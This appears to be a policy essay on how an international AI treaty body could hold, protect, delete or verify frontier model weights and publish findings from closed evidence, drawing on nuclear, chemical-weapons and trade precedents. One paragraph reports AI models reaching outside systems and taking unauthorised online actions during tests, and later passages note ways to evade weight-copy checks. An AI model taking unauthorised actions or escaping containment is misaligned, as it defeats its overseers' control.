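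Anyone who stole the weights would still need chips to run them, but not many. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the whole file and leave some room for the calculations. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and their draft requires monitoring only for clusters larger than 16 H100s. A thief could therefore run a stolen frontier model, for a few users at a time, on a cluster too small to require monitoring.

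Central storage increases the risk of theft even if the treaty body is as careful as the developers. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of having their model stolen in a given year, and each gives a copy to a treaty body with the same 5% risk. The chance of theft for any one model rises to almost 10%. A thief could also take all ten models by breaking into the treaty body instead of ten separate companies. Hackers have broken into international organisations that held much less valuable files.

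A treaty body that ran a model would also be responsible for containing it. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how testers can fail at this. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's models got into outside systems because an evaluator had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. Both tests used models without their usual cyber safeguards, which is how a treaty body would often want to test them.

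Finally, custody would give power to whoever controlled the treaty body. A director-general with runnable copies of every country's best models could use them to look for weaknesses in government networks. The vault would also have to be in some country, and diplomatic immunity would not stop that country's army from entering it. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, so smaller states might see weights held under it as a joint American and Chinese stockpile.

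### Could anyone keep the weights safe?

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
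| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

A treaty body that held frontier weights would need level 5 security, because the states with the most to gain from stealing them are also the best at hacking. No AI developer or international organisation has publicly shown that it meets this level.

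In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met even level 3. The leading developers have since improved, but not enough. RAND assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own August risk report treated protection against state hackers who exploit previously unknown flaws as beyond the scope of its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could meet that standard. Less powerful attackers have also succeeded. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI.

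Better security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, according to former White House official Brianna Rosen, quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). These steps could slow model development. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

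A treaty body would have the advantage that it could accept slow, isolated computers, because it would not be serving millions of customers or racing to train the next model. But a level 5 site needs special buildings and hardware that take years to plan. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level in the United States, which has far more money and expertise than any secretariat. The IAEA's regular budget is about half of what a level 5 attacker might spend on one operation.

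Even intelligence agencies can lose files this large. In 2016 a CIA employee stole a collection of the agency's hacking tools. In an internal review, the CIA estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and acknowledged that it might not have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published some of the material.

### Splitting the file as well as the key

Escrow reduces the danger from a single break-in. Suppose the treaty body used Shamir's scheme again, with five holders, any three of whom could open the file. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of stealing each share, the chance of getting at least three would be just under 1%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because two of the holders might be close allies or use the same software.

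An attacker could also copy the encrypted file and wait for a way to break the encryption. This risk became more pressing on 2 December, when, as Faisal reports, the US National Security Agency warned that recent, undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The treaty body could re-encrypt its own file with a stronger method, but that would not protect copies already taken.

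A treaty body could avoid relying on a cipher by splitting the weights between two vaults. Each byte of the weights is a number from 0 to 255. For each byte, a computer would choose a random number in the same range and store it in one vault. It would then add that number to the byte and store the sum in the other vault, starting again from 0 after 255. If the byte is 200 and the random number is 100, the second vault stores 44. A thief who got into only one vault would have random noise, which no skill at breaking codes could turn back into the weights. Storing the second file would cost very little.

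The vaults could be in rival countries, so that neither could run the model alone. Either country could also destroy the model for good by wiping its half. That would be useful for a banned model but a serious weakness for one held as evidence, which would need a backup of each half in the same country as the original.

Neither method protects weights while they are in use. A computer has to put the file back together before it can run the model, and whoever controls that computer then has a full copy.

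### Nuclear and smallpox precedents

The IAEA's practice of studying sensitive designs on a state's own premises is a good precedent for testing models at the developer's site. But inspectors can compare a reactor's drawings with the reactor, and its owner can't quickly replace the building. A developer can keep many versions of a model, show inspectors one and give customers another. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the hash of the model they tested with the hash of the model customers use.

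The IAEA's 1957 statute also lets it require states to deposit surplus plutonium and other weapon-usable material from the projects it supervises with the agency, to prevent stockpiling. Governments discussed an international plutonium store from 1978 to 1982 but could not agree on one. Belfield compares his joint project with President Eisenhower's earlier proposal, made in the 1950s, for an international "nuclear bank" to hold fissile material.

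Depositing plutonium reduces a state's own stock, but a state that deposits model weights may still have a perfect copy. The IAEA's statute also requires it to spread its stored material so that no region has a large concentration. Doing the same with weights would give thieves more places to attack.

The IAEA owns one large store of nuclear material, a fuel bank in Kazakhstan. Since 2019 it has held up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for member states that can't buy reactor fuel through normal channels. A thief would have to enrich the uranium much further to make a bomb, whereas stolen weights are ready to use. A reactor also uses up its fuel, but a country that borrowed a model could keep a copy after returning it. A better AI equivalent would be a reserve of network access to models, which the treaty body could cut off if a country broke the rules.

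Smallpox is a closer comparison because anyone with a live sample and a suitable laboratory can grow more of it. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their stocks or sent them to one of two laboratories, in the United States and Russia. The WHO inspects both laboratories and has an expert committee review proposed research, but the WHO does not hold the virus itself. An AI treaty could divide roles in the same way.

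The smallpox arrangement has had three problems. In 2014 American government scientists found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom in Maryland, so even a cooperative state had failed to count its own copies. A lost copy of model weights would be harder to find than a vial, and someone could duplicate it in minutes. Canadian researchers have since built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they ordered by mail, which suggested that a skilled team could make smallpox without access to either official stock. The World Health Assembly has also repeatedly postponed destroying those stocks. If an AI treaty allows temporary custody of weights, it should require their destruction on a fixed date unless the members vote to extend custody.

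*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that openly released weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, so governments should focus on controlling hardware. Custody is pointless once a developer has published its weights. Between 50 and 100 models exceeded MIRI's proposed cap in mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using those with published weights. They would restrict only further large-scale training. But a government can still guard an unpublished model that exists in one building.

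### A seized model

Suppose a state admits that it trained a forbidden model at a secret site and agrees to give up the model. Inspectors should disconnect the site at once, before an official can make another backup. They should then hash every large file, list the drives and question the engineers about other copies. MIRI's draft would let the council make a violator surrender its AI hardware, and the drives attached to that hardware might contain the weights.

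The inspectors would have reason to preserve the model for a while, since the committee may need to know how powerful it was and the accused state may want to repeat the tests. Both could work on isolated machines at the seized site, under joint guard. The treaty body would have custody during this period but would not have to move the model to its headquarters.

Other governments might ask for the model too, and the treaty should forbid the body from giving it to them. If states could get a rival's best model through a successful accusation, they would have a motive to make false accusations.

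After the tests, the treaty body could split the file between two vaults until the case ended and then destroy both halves. It should keep the file's hash to recognise an exact copy later. Anyone could evade that check by changing one weight, so the body might also keep a million of the trillion weights, chosen at random. The sample would be too small to run, but it would closely match the same positions in a lightly altered copy. A skilled thief could still evade this second check by rearranging the weights in a way that doesn't change what the model does.

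Taking the weights would not remove the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that training know-how, unlike weights, generally can't be isolated in one file. The state could train the model again if it still had the engineers and enough chips, so inspectors would have to watch the chips for years.

### A company in collapse

A bankrupt developer is a different problem, because it may have followed every rule. Its security staff may leave when it stops paying them, while its creditors press for a quick sale. In 2025 an American bankruptcy court approved the sale of 23andMe, a genetic testing company that held the DNA data of about 15 million people, for $305 million. An independent ombudsman reviewed the effect on customers' privacy, and the buyer promised to keep the company's privacy policies. A court might likewise treat frontier weights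 as a sensitive asset that it can sell with conditions, but the highest bidder could be a front for a foreign government.

The treaty should make each state deal with this in advance. A developer could set aside enough money to guard its weights for six months. At $5 million a month, that would be $30 million, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. A court could then sell the weights only to a state-licensed buyer that met the treaty's security standard.

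If no suitable buyer appeared, the home government would be the obvious guardian of the weights, but it might be tempted to give the frontier model to its armed forces. The company could instead split the weights file in front of inspectors and give one half to the government and the other to the treaty body. Each would destroy its half after a year unless a licensed buyer came forward. Creditors would lose money if the weights were destroyed, and the state would probably have to compensate them.

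### Can anyone prove deletion?

Inspectors can check that a single drive holds no model weights by filling it with random data and asking for all of the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a drive that returns every byte has no room for anything else, as long as the inspectors know its true capacity. But solid-state drives have hidden spare space for replacing worn-out memory, and if a 15-terabyte drive has 7% extra, that space could hold a whole one-terabyte model. Shredding the drive is simpler and more convincing. MIRI's draft already requires something similar for broken chips, which count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction.

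Neither method can show that no other copy exists. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the IAEA could compare the uranium it found with records of how much the country had produced. Inspectors can't make a similar comparison for weights, because copying them uses up no material.

The best available evidence that no other copies exist comes from records made before the deletion. Suppose a developer trained the model at a monitored site where the outgoing network link was slow and everyone who left was searched. If records going back to the first day of training show no unexplained transfer, inspectors can be fairly confident that they are destroying the last copy. They can't be as confident about a secret model that they discover a year after its training ended. In that case, the treaty body should certify that it destroyed the copies it found, and keep looking for others.

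### Which arrangement suits which purpose?

| Treaty purpose | Best arrangement | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the model that a developer released | Hash only | The developer must keep the weights for a set period |
| Routine safety tests | Test at the developer's site | Inspectors confirm the hash, and a third party keeps the logs |
| Tests that a developer may have rigged | Temporary transfer | Isolated computers, and destruction of the drives afterwards |
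| Hold a seized model or a bankrupt developer's weights | Escrow, with the file split between two vaults | A fixed date for destruction |
| Develop models jointly under a monopoly | Full copy | Level 5 security before training starts |

A body that only verifies compliance should not keep a full copy of a frontier model. It can do nearly all of its work without one, and no organisation has shown that it could protect the weights from the states that would most want them. Weak models are a reasonable exception. If a treaty capped training as low as MIRI proposes, or if a developer had already published the weights, a stolen copy would add little to what the thief could get elsewhere.

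Temporarily transferring a frontier model to the treaty body is harder to justify while the body is below level 5. The body should first try to repeat the test at the developer's site, with its own staff operating the machines. If the developer refuses, the secretariat can report that it could not verify the result. The body should ask for the weights only if outside specialists have tried to break into its facility and found it at least as secure as the developer's own.

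## How can findings be published while the evidence stays closed?

A treaty body that has counted a ministry's chips, tested a model or read a secret file has to tell others what it concluded. It cannot publish all its evidence without revealing the secrets it promised to protect, but outsiders would have no reason to believe a conclusion published without any evidence. The OPCW and the IAEA have both published serious accusations while keeping some of the evidence closed, and their reports show how much an agency can make public.

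### Three kinds of conclusion

In an invented case, a treaty caps any single training run at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and inspectors discover that State A has an undeclared data centre with 12,000 advanced chips. Electricity records show that the chips were busy for 200 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 30% to 45% of that speed, the site performed about 6 to 9 × 10²⁵ operations in total. This is a technical finding because it concerns a physical quantity and another engineer with the same records could repeat the calculation.

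State A admits that it should have declared the site, but claims that the chips ran hundreds of small jobs, none near the cap. To find that State A broke the cap, the compliance committee has to reject this explanation and decide that one run used more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That would be a finding of non-compliance, which applies a rule to the facts. An attribution of responsibility would also tie the run to somebody, such as the defence ministry or a named official.

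Uncertainty accumulates when each conclusion depends on the one before it. Suppose the investigators are 95% sure that the total was above the cap. If it was, they are 90% sure that a single run broke the cap, and if one did, they are 80% sure that the defence ministry ordered it. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of about 85% that a single run broke the cap and only about 68% that the ministry ordered it.

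A disputed measurement can be repeated, but a finding of non-compliance can bring sanctions on a whole country, and naming the person responsible can put them on trial. Outsiders are also less able to check these last two conclusions, because a satellite can show that a building gives off heat but not who gave an order. The treaty body should therefore publish more support for a finding of non-compliance than for a technical finding, and still more before it names anyone.

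The OPCW gives these judgements to different people. Its investigators establish facts, which can include who dropped a bomb. Member governments decide whether a state broke the convention, and courts decide whether anyone committed a crime, as the OPCW (2020) explained in its first report attributing attacks in Syria. Investigators can therefore attribute an attack before any finding of non-compliance, and they do not choose the penalty.

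### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia were found poisoned in Salisbury. A police officer, Nicholas Bailey, also fell ill. Britain identified the chemical and asked the OPCW to check the result.

The OPCW's published *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) is twelve paragraphs long and mostly describes procedure. The team took blood from all three patients after checking their official photo identification, and collected samples from places that might still be contaminated. It also received portions of the British authorities' samples to compare results. Laboratories approved by the OPCW then confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The summary does not give the chemical's name or structure, which are in a classified report that every state party can read.

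Outsiders could not check the chemistry, but they could judge whether Britain had a chance to swap the samples. They could also work out the chemical's missing name, because the British government had already told Parliament that it was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. When a treaty body publicly confirms a state's claim, it also confirms the details the state has already made public, so it should check the state's public statements before deciding what to delete.

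The team did not investigate who carried out the poisoning. It did note that the chemical was very pure, which could suggest to readers that a well-equipped laboratory had made it. Britain blamed Russia based on its own evidence. An AI treaty body should expect governments to use its technical findings in the same way, and should state plainly which questions it has not examined.

The summary gives no reason for withholding the structure, but the most likely reason is that it could help someone make the poison. In November 2019 the convention's members added Novichok agents to its public lists of controlled chemicals, with descriptions of their structures. Much of the information was therefore public within 20 months, so a public summary should include a date for reviewing what it leaves out.

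### Attributing attacks in Syria

In 2018 the OPCW's members ordered its secretariat to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Syria rejected the decision and refused a visa to the head of the investigation team. The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It concluded that Syrian air force jets had dropped sarin bombs in two of them and that a helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine through a hospital roof in the third. It named the jets' brigade and airbase. The fourth report, in 2024, instead attributed a mustard gas attack to Islamic State.

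The team identifies a perpetrator only if it has "reasonable grounds", meaning enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that the person or organisation was involved. The OPCW describes this standard as consistent with those used in criminal prosecutions, but its examples are the tests for arresting a suspect or issuing a warrant, and a court would need much stronger evidence to convict. The standard suits investigators who pass their results to others for a decision, but it would be too low for a finding that led directly to penalties.

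In the fifth report (OPCW, 2026), investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of a unit called the Tiger Forces, dropped a chlorine cylinder in an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The cylinder injured 35 people and affected dozens more. The investigators describe their sources by kind and number: more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. They also consulted specialists who had not worked on the incident before. In 2020 the team had also listed 16 organisations it approached for information, leaving out any that did not agree to be named.

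These numbers show how hard the team worked, but not how good the evidence was. The team's reasoning is more useful to a sceptic. To find out where the helicopter came from, the team began with 13 airbases within its range. It ruled out six held by opposition forces, which had no crewed aircraft, and Aleppo's airport, which it judged unsuitable for the operation. Satellite images showed this type of helicopter at only four of the remaining six. Outsiders with maps and satellite images could repeat much of this. The team then relied on former pilots, military experts, witnesses and other information to narrow the four bases to one, so outsiders have to take more of this step on trust.

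The team also explained why it rejected other possibilities, such as someone staging the attack with an old cylinder. The cylinder's paint contained a chemical that forms on contact with chlorine, with 21 times as much near the neck as on the body. This fits a leak from the top, and any independent chemist can examine that argument.

The OPCW also stated publicly that its evidence could not support some conclusions. The investigators had information that an attack of this kind would require orders, but they could not establish the chain of command for this one. Similarly, an AI treaty body could often show what a data centre did but not who approved it.

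### What the redactions show

The fifth report names military units but blacks out their commanders' names. It even blacks out the name of the president who fled Syria on 8 December 2024, which anyone can find in a newspaper. A uniform rule against naming individuals may be fairer than case-by-case decisions, because these people have not been tried. But deleting a famous name protects nobody, and it may lead readers to suspect that the other deletions are equally pointless.

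The missing paragraphs are in an annex marked Highly Protected, the OPCW's top classification level. The public can see only one sentence of this annex, which contains the document's number and a notice that all states parties may read it, but no explanation for the deletions. The first report has a similar annex and another for its sarin analysis. The chlorine analysis in the fifth report is mostly public. The OPCW does not explain the difference, but chlorine is a common industrial chemical, and details about sarin could be more useful to someone planning an attack.

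The annexes are open to every member, so the Syrian government could read the deleted paragraphs of the first report in 2020. Those paragraphs could not safely include anything that would have exposed a witness to that government. The team keeps such material in its own files, on a network with no outside connection, and gives its staff access only to what they need. In practice, there are three sets of readers: the public, the member governments and the investigators.

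Governments decided what to do about the findings. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had imposed this penalty on any country. The OPCW's executive council restored the rights on 9 July 2026, after Syria's new government opened undeclared weapons sites to inspectors, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

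### Using intelligence about Iran

Nuclear inspectors faced a harder problem in 2011, because much of their evidence came from intelligence services. On 8 November the IAEA (2011) sent its governing board and the UN Security Council a report on possible military work in Iran's nuclear programme. Only member states could read it, and the agency could not publish it unless the board agreed. The board released it ten days later.

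In that report, the IAEA (2011) concluded that Iran had carried out work relevant to a nuclear explosive device, under a structured programme, before the end of 2003. It did not conclude that Iran had built a weapon. It had less evidence about later years and wrote only that some of the work "may still be ongoing".

The report's annex has a section on the credibility of the sources. One unnamed member state had supplied more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings. The agency met that state several times to ask about the documents' origin and the forensic tests the state had run on them. More than ten member states supplied other material, including financial and travel records. The agency compared all this with satellite images, its own inspections and interviews, including one with a leading figure in the secret network that had supplied Iran. The accounts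 were consistent on the technical details, the people involved and the dates, and the agency judged the information to be "overall, credible".

This told outsiders much about the checking without identifying the suppliers, but it left two gaps. First, "overall" described the whole collection, so readers could not tell whether the agency doubted particular documents. Iran had confirmed some of the names and places in the thousand pages but called the documents forgeries. Second, intelligence services share information with their allies, so several countries might have passed on reports from a single informant. The agency described its sources as independent, but readers could not check this. An AI treaty body should grade the credibility of each main piece of evidence separately and state how many independent sources support it.

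The same report contains a much simpler finding, which required no judgement about informants. At one laboratory, inspectors measured 19.8 kilograms less nuclear material than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared, a gap of about 7%. The IAEA published both figures and said it was working with Iran to resolve the difference.

According to Iran Watch's *Communication from Iran to the IAEA* (2011), Iran sent the agency a public reply on 8 December. By then the accusation had been public for almost three weeks. An AI treaty body could avoid this delay by publishing the accused state's reply with the finding.

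### Publishing data without a verdict

The organisation that monitors nuclear tests leaves accusations to governments. The 1996 treaty banning such tests is not in force, but its stations already monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and collect radioactive particles. A data centre in Vienna sends the recordings to the countries that have signed the treaty, with lists of the events it has detected. It can also filter out events that look natural. The countries themselves judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

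Any government can analyse the recordings and reach its own conclusion, which protects the organisation from charges of political bias. University researchers can also compare the results with readings from their own instruments. But countries without experts may accept the opinion of a powerful ally, and if governments disagree about an ambiguous event, the organisation will not settle the dispute.

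An AI treaty body could use this approach for information that is not very sensitive, such as national chip totals or satellite images of large building sites. It could send this information to every member and let the members look for discrepancies. The approach would not work for training logs or detailed power readings, because the raw data are what must be kept secret. Somebody has to examine those records on behalf of everyone else, and the treaty body has to give its own conclusion.

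### Who can approve a release

The OPCW has detailed rules for releasing confidential information to outsiders, such as another international organisation. The Director-General first drafts a proposal and consults those concerned. Where possible, staff turn the material into a less sensitive form. The recipient must need the information for a task connected with the convention, and the Director-General must confirm that the recipient can protect it. The release can carry conditions, such as destroying the document after a set period or viewing it only on a screen during a meeting.

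If the state that supplied the information, or that the information describes, requests or consents to its release, no further consultation is needed. Otherwise, the executive council or the full conference of members must decide. The rules also require the Director-General to get the state's written consent, but forbid the state to withhold consent to avoid its obligations under the convention. They do not specify what happens if a state refuses anyway. A government that wanted to block a release and its accusers would each quote the part of the rule that supported them.

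The Syrian investigations largely avoided this problem because the members had ordered the reports in advance. An AI treaty should do the same for every finding of non-compliance. It could require the secretariat to publish a summary within 30 days of the committee's decision. The accused state could ask for deletions to protect commercial secrets, national security or public safety, and the disputes panel proposed earlier would settle any disagreement. The state could not block publication of the finding itself, its confidence level or the list of what was missing.

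### An override for grave danger

A treaty body may learn of a danger that seems too urgent for these procedures. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body share detailed information with governments or the public if the body's director-general "deems that this may be necessary" to reduce the chance of human extinction.

The argument for such a power is that trade secrets matter very little compared with human survival, and a council of governments could be slow or compromised. Under the draft, the technical body would have to give the council's first two members, the United States and China, everything it learned. If the two governments agreed to keep quiet about a dangerous project, the director-general might be the only person able to warn everyone else.

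But the wording sets a very low bar. If the body receives ten alarming reports in a year, each with a 1% chance of being true, disclosure "may" be necessary in all ten cases. If the director-general published the details every time, he or she would expose ten sets of secrets, with only about a 10% chance that any of the dangers was real, and states that expected this would share less.

Publication could also increase the danger. If a developer had found a cheap way to train a forbidden model, a detailed warning would reveal the method to everyone. A mistaken warning could start a war, because the draft allows states to use force as a last resort against projects aimed at superintelligence. Under the draft, a state that used force would have to explain publicly what it had attacked and when it would stop, but it would not have to publish its evidence.

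Other parts of the draft offer only weak protection against misuse. Either of the first two council members could veto a decision of the technical body, and together they could dismiss its head, but neither step would make published information secret again. The draft handles urgent changes to its computation limits more carefully. The director-general can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This safeguard works for limits because the council can change them back.

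Scher and colleagues acknowledge a tension between this clause and the draft's promises of confidentiality. They reply that the IAEA's duty to protect secrets has not stopped it from publishing regular, detailed reports. The IAEA's record shows that an agency can publish a lot while keeping secrets, but it does little to support letting one official override confidentiality, since in 2011 the head of the IAEA could not publish even the Iran report without the board's approval.

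A safer override would have three steps.

| Step | What the treaty body releases | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The danger and how to reduce it, without secret details | The director-general alone, immediately |
| Details for those at risk | What specific governments or companies need to protect themselves | The director-general and one member of the disputes panel, within 24 hours |
| Details for the public | Secret information that people need in order to act | All three panel members, within 72 hours |

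At the third step, the panel would have to agree that the danger was probably real and that publishing the details would reduce it. The treaty should ban the release of model weights, weapon recipes and the names of witnesses, because none of these would help the public protect itself. This procedure could still be too slow if a model were spreading between data centres. In most such emergencies, though, operators would need to know what to switch off, and the director-general could tell them in the first warning.

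### Three versions of one finding

State A's undeclared data centre shows how these parts could work together. Suppose the treaty requires "clear and convincing" evidence for a finding of non-compliance, and defines that standard as a probability of at least 75%. The five members of the cleared sub-panel have read the secret file. The public version of the finding could read as follows.

> State A carried out a training run above the treaty's cap of 5 × 10²⁵ operations at a data centre that it had not declared. The reviewers estimate the probability of this at about 85%, and the treaty requires at least 75% for this finding. Inspectors counted the chips and examined the cables between them. Electricity records for 200 days indicate that the site performed between 6 and 9 × 10²⁵ operations in total. Satellite images and accounts from people with direct knowledge of the project support the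 conclusion that a single run exceeded the cap. State A denies this, and its reply is attached. We have not established who ordered the run. We have withheld the site's address for security reasons, the training method because it is a commercial secret, and details that could identify our sources. One withheld set of power readings fits State A's explanation better than ours. Four of the five reviewers support the finding. The fifth believes that two separate runs, each below the cap, could explain the records. An independent certifier has compared this summary with the full file.

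The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, and the confidence level shows how far the evidence exceeds that standard. Without both, readers could not tell an 85% case from a 99% case. The summary leaves out the defence ministry because a 68% probability is below the standard. The treaty body might have named the ministry under the OPCW's "reasonable grounds" standard.

The public version should include the dissent because it shows experts what to examine. If the dispute is over whether there were two runs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, each legal under the cap, or one run of 8 × 10²⁵, an outside engineer might know how to tell the difference. Disagreements are also likely to become public eventually, as they did after the OPCW's investigation of an attack at Douma, and they do more damage if they were concealed in the official account.

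States parties and cleared reviewers would receive more.

| Subject | States parties | Cleared reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The chip count, running time and full calculation | The original meter readings and any surviving logs |
| Site | The region | The address, floor plan and network map |
| Training method | Whether it appears to be new | The code, which they read at the site |
| Witnesses | How many there were and whether they agreed | Their statements, with names only if essential |
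| Intelligence | The number of independent sources and the credibility of each | The original material, under the supplier's conditions |
| Who ordered the run | That the question remains open | The evidence about the defence ministry |
| Dissent | The argument, with secret details removed | The full argument |

Governments need the chip count to correct State A's declared total. They do not yet need the evidence about the ministry, and a suspicion sent to more than a hundred governments would soon be public. If better evidence raised the probability above 75%, the treaty body could issue an attribution to states parties and then to the public.

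All three versions should have the same numbered paragraphs, with a short label in place of each deletion, such as "commercial secret, 40 words". Readers could then see how much was missing from each part of the argument. The treaty body would have to be careful with small numbers. If only 20 engineers worked at the site and three had left the country, "two former engineers" could let State A identify the witnesses. The public version would therefore mention only "people with direct knowledge".

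The secretariat could also publish a hash of the full report on the same day. Years later, when some of the secrets had expired, reviewers could check that nobody had rewritten the report. As with hashed chip counts, the secretariat should add a long random number to the report before hashing it, so that nobody could recover a deleted name by guessing.

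## Can a closed case be contested and independently reviewed?

In the invented case above, State A could object that the committee relied on witnesses and intelligence that State A's lawyers had never seen. The objection has three premises: that a finding is fair only if the accused can answer it, that the accused can't answer without knowing the case against it, and that closed evidence hides that case. If all three are true, no finding that rests on closed evidence is fair.

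The claim that closed evidence hides the case is the weakest of these, because the treaty body can disclose its allegation while keeping the evidence closed. State A can do little but deny a general allegation that it broke the cap. But if the treaty body alleges that 12,000 chips at a named site worked on a single run between March and September, State A can produce job logs and maintenance records for those months, even if it never learns who informed on it. Some of the evidence also comes from State A's own data centre, so it is secret from other governments but not from State A.

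Part of the objection still holds. State A could contradict the allegation, but it could not show that the main witness was an engineer it had dismissed for fraud, because it would not know who the witness was. Someone else would have to test the witness's evidence.

### Trade disputes

Under the procedures in the WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States*, a government that files a confidential submission with a trade panel must provide a publishable summary if any member asks for one.

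The United States and the European Union needed stricter rules when they accused each other of illegally subsidising Boeing and Airbus. The 2012 procedures for the Airbus case set two levels of confidential information. Business confidential information is unpublished material that could harm the company it came from if disclosed. Highly sensitive business information could do exceptional harm if disclosed, and includes aircraft prices, sales campaigns and production costs.

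Each side could choose up to 30 officials and 20 outside advisers to read the other's highly sensitive files. The advisers could not work for an aircraft maker, although a maker's outside lawyers could qualify. The Americans read European files in a locked room at the EU's delegation in Washington, and the Europeans read American files at the US mission in Brussels. Readers signed a log and could take away only handwritten notes or aggregated figures. Other governments that had joined the case could not see these files.

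The rules also limited what each side could hide. Readers had to be able to understand the substance of a submission from its redacted version, and the panel settled disagreements about whether they could. A government could not label a legal conclusion highly sensitive just because it rested on secret prices. It could move price trends down one secrecy level by converting them to an index, so that a fall from $80 million to $72 million became a fall from 100 to 90. But if the panel rejected a secrecy label, the government could withdraw the document instead of lowering the label.

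The public saw much less. The WTO filmed the opening statements, stopping the camera for secret passages, and showed the recording two days later. The WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2019* includes the later Boeing report with both kinds of secret marked as removed.

This system answers most of the objection because the accused government's own lawyers can read the evidence. An AI treaty could use it when a case against State A relies on training details from a developer in State B. It would not work for intelligence, because lawyers loyal to State A might recognise an informant, and no professional code would reassure the government that recruited the informant.

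A government may also distrust the system. Carnegie and Carson recount an aircraft dispute with Brazil in which Canada withheld data, considering the panel's confidentiality rules too weak. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a panel may draw an adverse inference from such a refusal, meaning it may assume that the missing information would have hurt the government's case. An AI committee could do the same with commercial data if it had offered a secure way to show them. For military secrets, it should only record that the state had not demonstrated compliance.

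### Evidence that its supplier still controls

Rule 70 was the most important of the confidentiality rules that helped the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) obtain intelligence from governments. The ICTY's *Decision on the Interpretation and Application of Rule 70* (2002) sets out the rule in full.

Suppose a government gave the prosecutor a satellite image of a possible mass grave. The prosecutor could send a team to dig there and use whatever it found, without disclosing the image. To use the image itself in court, the prosecutor needed the government's consent and had to show it to the accused first. Even then, the judges could not order the government to supply more evidence or summon its officials. A witness testifying about the image could cite confidentiality and refuse to answer questions.

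In 2002, during Slobodan Milošević's trial, appeal judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that the tribunal could check little more than whether a supplier had given information in confidence. The prosecutor's statement might be enough to establish that. The judges could still exclude evidence if the need for a fair trial substantially outweighed its value as proof.

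In 2007 the tribunal's judges excluded the testimony of Wesley Clark, who had commanded NATO's forces during the 1999 Kosovo war. According to *Restriction of scope of testimony under Rule 70*, from the IRMCT, which succeeded the tribunal, they did so because the supplier insisted on approving any questions outside an agreed range. That would have forced defence lawyers to reveal their plans to the supplier, and Clark could then have prepared his answers.

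A supplier's control over its documents does more damage when they might help the accused. Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader charged with using child soldiers, was due to stand trial at the International Criminal Court on 23 June 2008. Ten days before, the judges halted the case. According to the court's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008), prosecutors held about 207 items they could not show him, 156 of them from the United Nations. About 95 might have helped to clear him, reduced his guilt or weakened the evidence against him. The other 112 were relevant to preparing his defence. The items included evidence that he had tried to demobilise child soldiers and that he had too little command over those who committed the crimes.

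The prosecutors had promised the suppliers confidentiality, so they could not show most of the items even to the judges. They argued that none of it would affect the verdict. The judges replied that only they could decide that, and that they needed the original documents, not summaries. They also found that prosecutors had routinely gathered trial evidence under a rule meant for obtaining occasional leads.

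The appeal judges upheld the halt in October. In the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008), they held that trial judges must receive such material but may not pass it to the defence without the supplier's consent. By then the suppliers had agreed to let the trial judges read everything, and the trial began in January 2009. The trial judges halted it again in July 2010 because prosecutors had disobeyed orders to disclose an intermediary's identity, as International Justice Monitor (2010) reported. They convicted Lubanga in 2012.

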